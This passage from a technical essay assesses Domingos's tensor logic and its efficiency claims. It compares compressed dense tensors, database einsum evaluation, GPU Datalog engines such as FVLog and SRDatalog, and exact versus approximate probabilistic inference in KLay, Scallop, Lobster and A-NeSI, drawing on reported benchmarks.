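The database uses the list of neighbours to match N with M, and a numerical routine adds whole vectors along d. An algorithm decides which letters to capitalise by estimating the computing resources each option would need.

One example is a graph with 100 million nodes, 1,000 neighbours per node and vectors of 8,192 numbers. If the database gives every number its own row, the first join produces about 820 trillion rows. Keeping the vectors whole reduces this to 100 billion. The database can also leave out blocks that contain only zeros, but this is safe only if the operations form a semiring. With `avg=`, for instance, the average of 4 and 0 is 2, but leaving out the zero would give 4.

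Other database researchers agree that dense data should stay in blocks. *EinDecomp* (2024) predicts that a relational system working on single numbers will never compete with PyTorch, and *Hojabr* (2025) calls it "typically impractical" to store dense tensors as relations.

An ordinary database can evaluate einsums quickly when the data is sparse. *Efficient and Portable Einstein Summation in SQL* (Blacher et al., 2023) translates einsums into database queries. One of its test datasets had 1.8 million facts about the Olympics, which would need more than 500 petabytes as a full tensor. The fastest database, HyPer, answered a query about gold medallists 29 times a second, compared with 0.74 times a second for RDFLib, a Python library for such data. On a dense task, inference in a small graphical model, the einsum library opt_einsum was much faster than any of the databases.

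Domingos also expects tensor logic to benefit from the full range of database query optimisation, but the optimiser can be too slow for einsums with hundreds of tensors. DuckDB, another database, had not finished planning one such query after five hours. It performed satisfactorily once Blacher and colleagues turned its optimiser off.

The anonymous reviewer for Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence objects that a 2018 paper had already worked out this division of labour, with proven bounds on the computing resources it needs. Domingos gives it one paragraph, so the reviewer reasonably calls the treatment underdeveloped. A compromise is to keep the facts in a list but run everything on the GPU. *Insum* (2025) uses einsums whose indices can be lookups in another array, so a program can go through the list of flights and fetch only the vectors it needs. Its compiler produced faster code than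 hand-written sparse programs.

### Is compression exponentially more efficient?

Domingos prefers his other proposal, which converts the sparse tensors into dense ones by Tucker decomposition and runs everything on GPUs. He calls this "exponentially more efficient than operating directly on the sparse tensors" and says that even a random decomposition is good enough. The random version is the sum of outer products that he also uses to embed relations. For the relation with 3,000 facts, the options compare as follows:

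| Storage | Numbers stored | Operations for a two-step rule |
|---|---|---|
| full matrix | 211 million | 3 trillion |
| compressed, 10,000 dimensions | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| compressed, 256 dimensions | 65,536 | 17 million |
| list of facts | 6,000 | about 30,000 |

The compressed versions also need the vectors themselves, which add 3.7 million numbers at 256 dimensions, although all relations can share them.

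The claim is right for a comparison with the full tensor. With 256 dimensions, each extra argument in a relation multiplies the saving by 57. But a list of facts doesn't store the empty cells either, and an extra argument adds only one number per fact. Domingos makes this point when he introduces relations as a compact way to store sparse tensors. The compressed form of this relation is at least ten times larger than the list.

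Storing more facts doesn't change this if the vectors are random. With m dimensions, the compressed relation has m² numbers and a list of N facts has 2N, so they are the same size when N is m²/2. The stored facts add noise of about √N/m to each answer. When the sizes are equal, that noise is 0.71 for any m, and a test with a threshold of ½ fails about a quarter of the time. Reducing the noise to 0.1 takes 100 numbers per fact, 50 times as many as the list uses. Learned vectors can do better when the facts follow a simple pattern, as the two waves of flights did.

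Compression makes the arithmetic regular. If a GPU runs the join at 0.1% of its full speed, the 30,000 matches take as long as 30 million dense multiplications, so the version with 256 dimensions could match the join's speed. But about one in five of that version's tests fails for a hub with 100 destinations. The version with 10,000 dimensions is accurate enough, but it would be more than 30,000 times slower than the join.

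### Exact rules on GPUs

Recent Datalog engines further weaken the case for compression, because they run joins quickly on GPUs without it. *Column-Oriented Datalog on the GPU* (Sun, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) presents FVLog, which stores each column of a relation as one continuous array. FVLog counts the matches before writing any results, so each thread can write to its own assigned location without waiting for the others. On a recursive query over a graph with 552,020 edges, FVLog took 7.5 seconds, while Soufflé, a leading engine for CPUs, took 151.5 seconds.

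They attribute the gain mainly to the GPU's memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read and write data. *Terascale Query Processing in the Browser* (2026) likewise describes large recursive queries as limited by bandwidth, since every round reads through millions of rows. But bandwidth can't be the whole explanation, because on another benchmark FVLog ran 15 to 40 times faster on the GPU than a CPU version with similar data structures, and the GPU had only about eight times the bandwidth.

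Rules with many conditions were harder to handle. To find round trips of three flights, earlier GPU engines first listed every two-leg trip and then looked for a flight back. A hub with 1,000 arrivals and 1,000 departures produces a million two-leg trips, even if none of them has a flight back, and these engines ran out of memory on realistic programs. An einsum library that multiplies tensors two at a time has the same problem. *Scaling Worst-Case Optimal Datalog to GPUs* (Sun, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes SRDatalog, which avoids the problem by choosing one city at a time and dropping any city that can't be part of a round trip.

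SRDatalog's speed advantage over Soufflé tends to be smaller when the recursion takes more rounds. On five datasets that reached their fixpoint within 34 rounds, SRDatalog was 40 to 214 times faster. On twelve that took between 167 and 2,322 rounds, it was 5 to 51 times faster. Most rounds in the long runs add only a few facts, which is too little work to keep thousands of threads busy. A neural network with a fixed number of layers doesn't have this problem.

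### Why exact probabilities are hard

These engines work with true/false facts. Training through rules usually requires probabilities, and computing them exactly is hard for any system, whatever notation it uses. If every basic statement in a formula has probability ½, weighted model counting gives the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ⁿ, where n is the number of statements. A fast exact method would therefore also count the satisfying assignments of any formula quickly. That problem is #P-complete, which makes it at least as hard as deciding whether a formula has any satisfying assignment. No known method is fast for every formula.

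Some formulas can still be easy. Blacher and colleagues took one with 378 variables from a software installer and wrote the count as an einsum. The database SQLite computed it 52 times a second, and opt_einsum computed it 21 times a second. SQLite was faster because many intermediate results were sparse.

Compiling a formula into a circuit can take exponential time, but each later evaluation takes time proportional to the circuit's size. Since training evaluates the same circuit thousands of times, the initial compilation can be worthwhile.

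Circuits are sparse too, and systems such as DeepProbLog evaluated them one node at a time. *KLay* (Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024) sorts the nodes into layers, so that each layer depends only on the one before. Each layer has one list of indices for the values to read and another for the nodes to combine them into. Standard neural network libraries can process these lists in parallel.

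One of their circuits, for finding a cheap path across a 12 by 12 map, has 1.1 million nodes. These are the times for one training pass through it:

| Method | CPU | GPU |
|---|---|---|
| one node at a time | 11,485 ms | 18,931 ms |
| KLay | 18.6 ms | 1.6 ms |

Before KLay reorganised the circuit, evaluating it was slower on the GPU than on the CPU. The reorganisation made evaluation on the CPU about 600 times faster, and moving to the GPU made it another 12 times faster. The neural network in the same system took 2.8 milliseconds on the GPU, so the logic was no longer the slower part.

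KLay doesn't make the circuits much smaller. The circuit for adding two handwritten numbers had 776 nodes when each number had one digit, 12,660 when each had two and about a million when each had three.

### Giving up exactness for speed

Scallop limits computation by keeping only the most probable derivations of each fact. If each of the four flights runs with probability 0.5, each route from A to D has probability 0.25. A program that keeps one derivation returns 0.25 for the trip instead of the correct 0.4375, and the other route gets no gradient.

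The time saved by approximation varies a great deal. *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (Sinha, Premsri and colleagues, 2026) reports training times per example. For questions about simple images, DeepProbLog took 755 milliseconds and Scallop took 13. For sums of two handwritten digits, DeepProbLog was slightly faster, at 5.8 milliseconds to Scallop's 6.5. Approximation can also be slower than a better exact method. In Maene and colleagues' test with two-digit numbers, Scallop took 601 seconds for one round of training, while KLay, an exact method, took 1.25 seconds.

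Scallop's logic runs only on CPUs. Its successor, *Lobster* (Biberstein, Devietti and colleagues, 2025), runs the same programs on a GPU. In its training experiments, Lobster kept a single derivation and trained 1.2 to 16 times faster than Scallop. On Pathfinder, a task that asks whether a dashed line connects two dots in an image, training time fell only from 41 hours to 32, because Lobster didn't speed up the neural network, which already ran on a GPU. The logic may still be worth the time on this task, because the combined system was 87% accurate, compared with 71% for a purely neural one.

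*A-NESI* (van Krieken, Thanapalasingam and colleagues, 2022) estimates the count with another neural network. For addition, the program generates random probabilities for the digits, draws digits from them and adds those digits exactly. The network learns to predict the sum from the probabilities, so this training needs no images. Gradients for the digit reader then pass through this network instead of a circuit.

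The method handled numbers with 15 digits, while competing systems had reached four. Exact inference at that length would have to consider about 10¹⁵ possibilities per question. The gradients are biased because the estimate is imperfect. But the final system doesn't have to rely on the estimate, because it can take the most probable digits and add them with the exact rule. The approximation then affects only what the digit reader learns.

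### Which strengths survive at which size

The main measurements used different hardware and baselines, so the speed-ups don't rank the systems:

| System | Task | Hardware | Baseline | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FVLog | recursive query, 552,020 edges | H100 GPU | Soufflé, 64-core CPU | 20 |
| SRDatalog | 17 datasets, mostly program analysis | RTX 6000 Ada GPU | Soufflé, 32-core CPU | 26 on average |
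| Lobster | eight applications | mostly RTX 2080 Ti GPU | Scallop, 40 CPU cores | 5.3 on average |
| KLay | path circuit, 1.1 million nodes | RTX 4090 GPU | one node at a time, desktop CPU | 7,200 |
| SQLite | counting solutions, 378 variables | 18-core CPU | opt_einsum, same CPU | 2.5 |

The fairest comparison between a GPU and a CPU is the one for SRDatalog, because both machines rent for about a dollar an hour.

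On very small problems, a GPU may not help. In one test, Lobster was 40% slower than Scallop on the shortest RNA sequence, though often about 100 times faster on longer ones. KLay was equally fast on a CPU and a GPU for a 4 by 4 Sudoku.

Exact true/false rules scale best. SRDatalog derived 865 million facts from a graph with 552,020 edges in five seconds, while keeping all of Datalog's guarantees. The limit is GPU memory, which has to hold the derived facts, and these can far outnumber the original ones.

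Exact probabilities become impractical to compute much sooner as problems grow. KLay can train through a circuit with a million nodes in milliseconds, but adding three-digit numbers requires a circuit that large. ProbLog, the exact system that DeepProbLog builds on, exceeded a two-hour limit on nearly all of the larger tasks in Lobster's tests. Beyond that size, a programmer who wants gradients through the rules has to accept approximate ones, as in Lobster and A-NeSI.

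A program that derives a graph with fixed rules and then trains only a neural network on it avoids this choice, because it can run the rules exactly on a GPU, once, before training starts. Tensor logic could express both steps in one language, but its speed on such a program is unknown because it has no direct GPU implementation.
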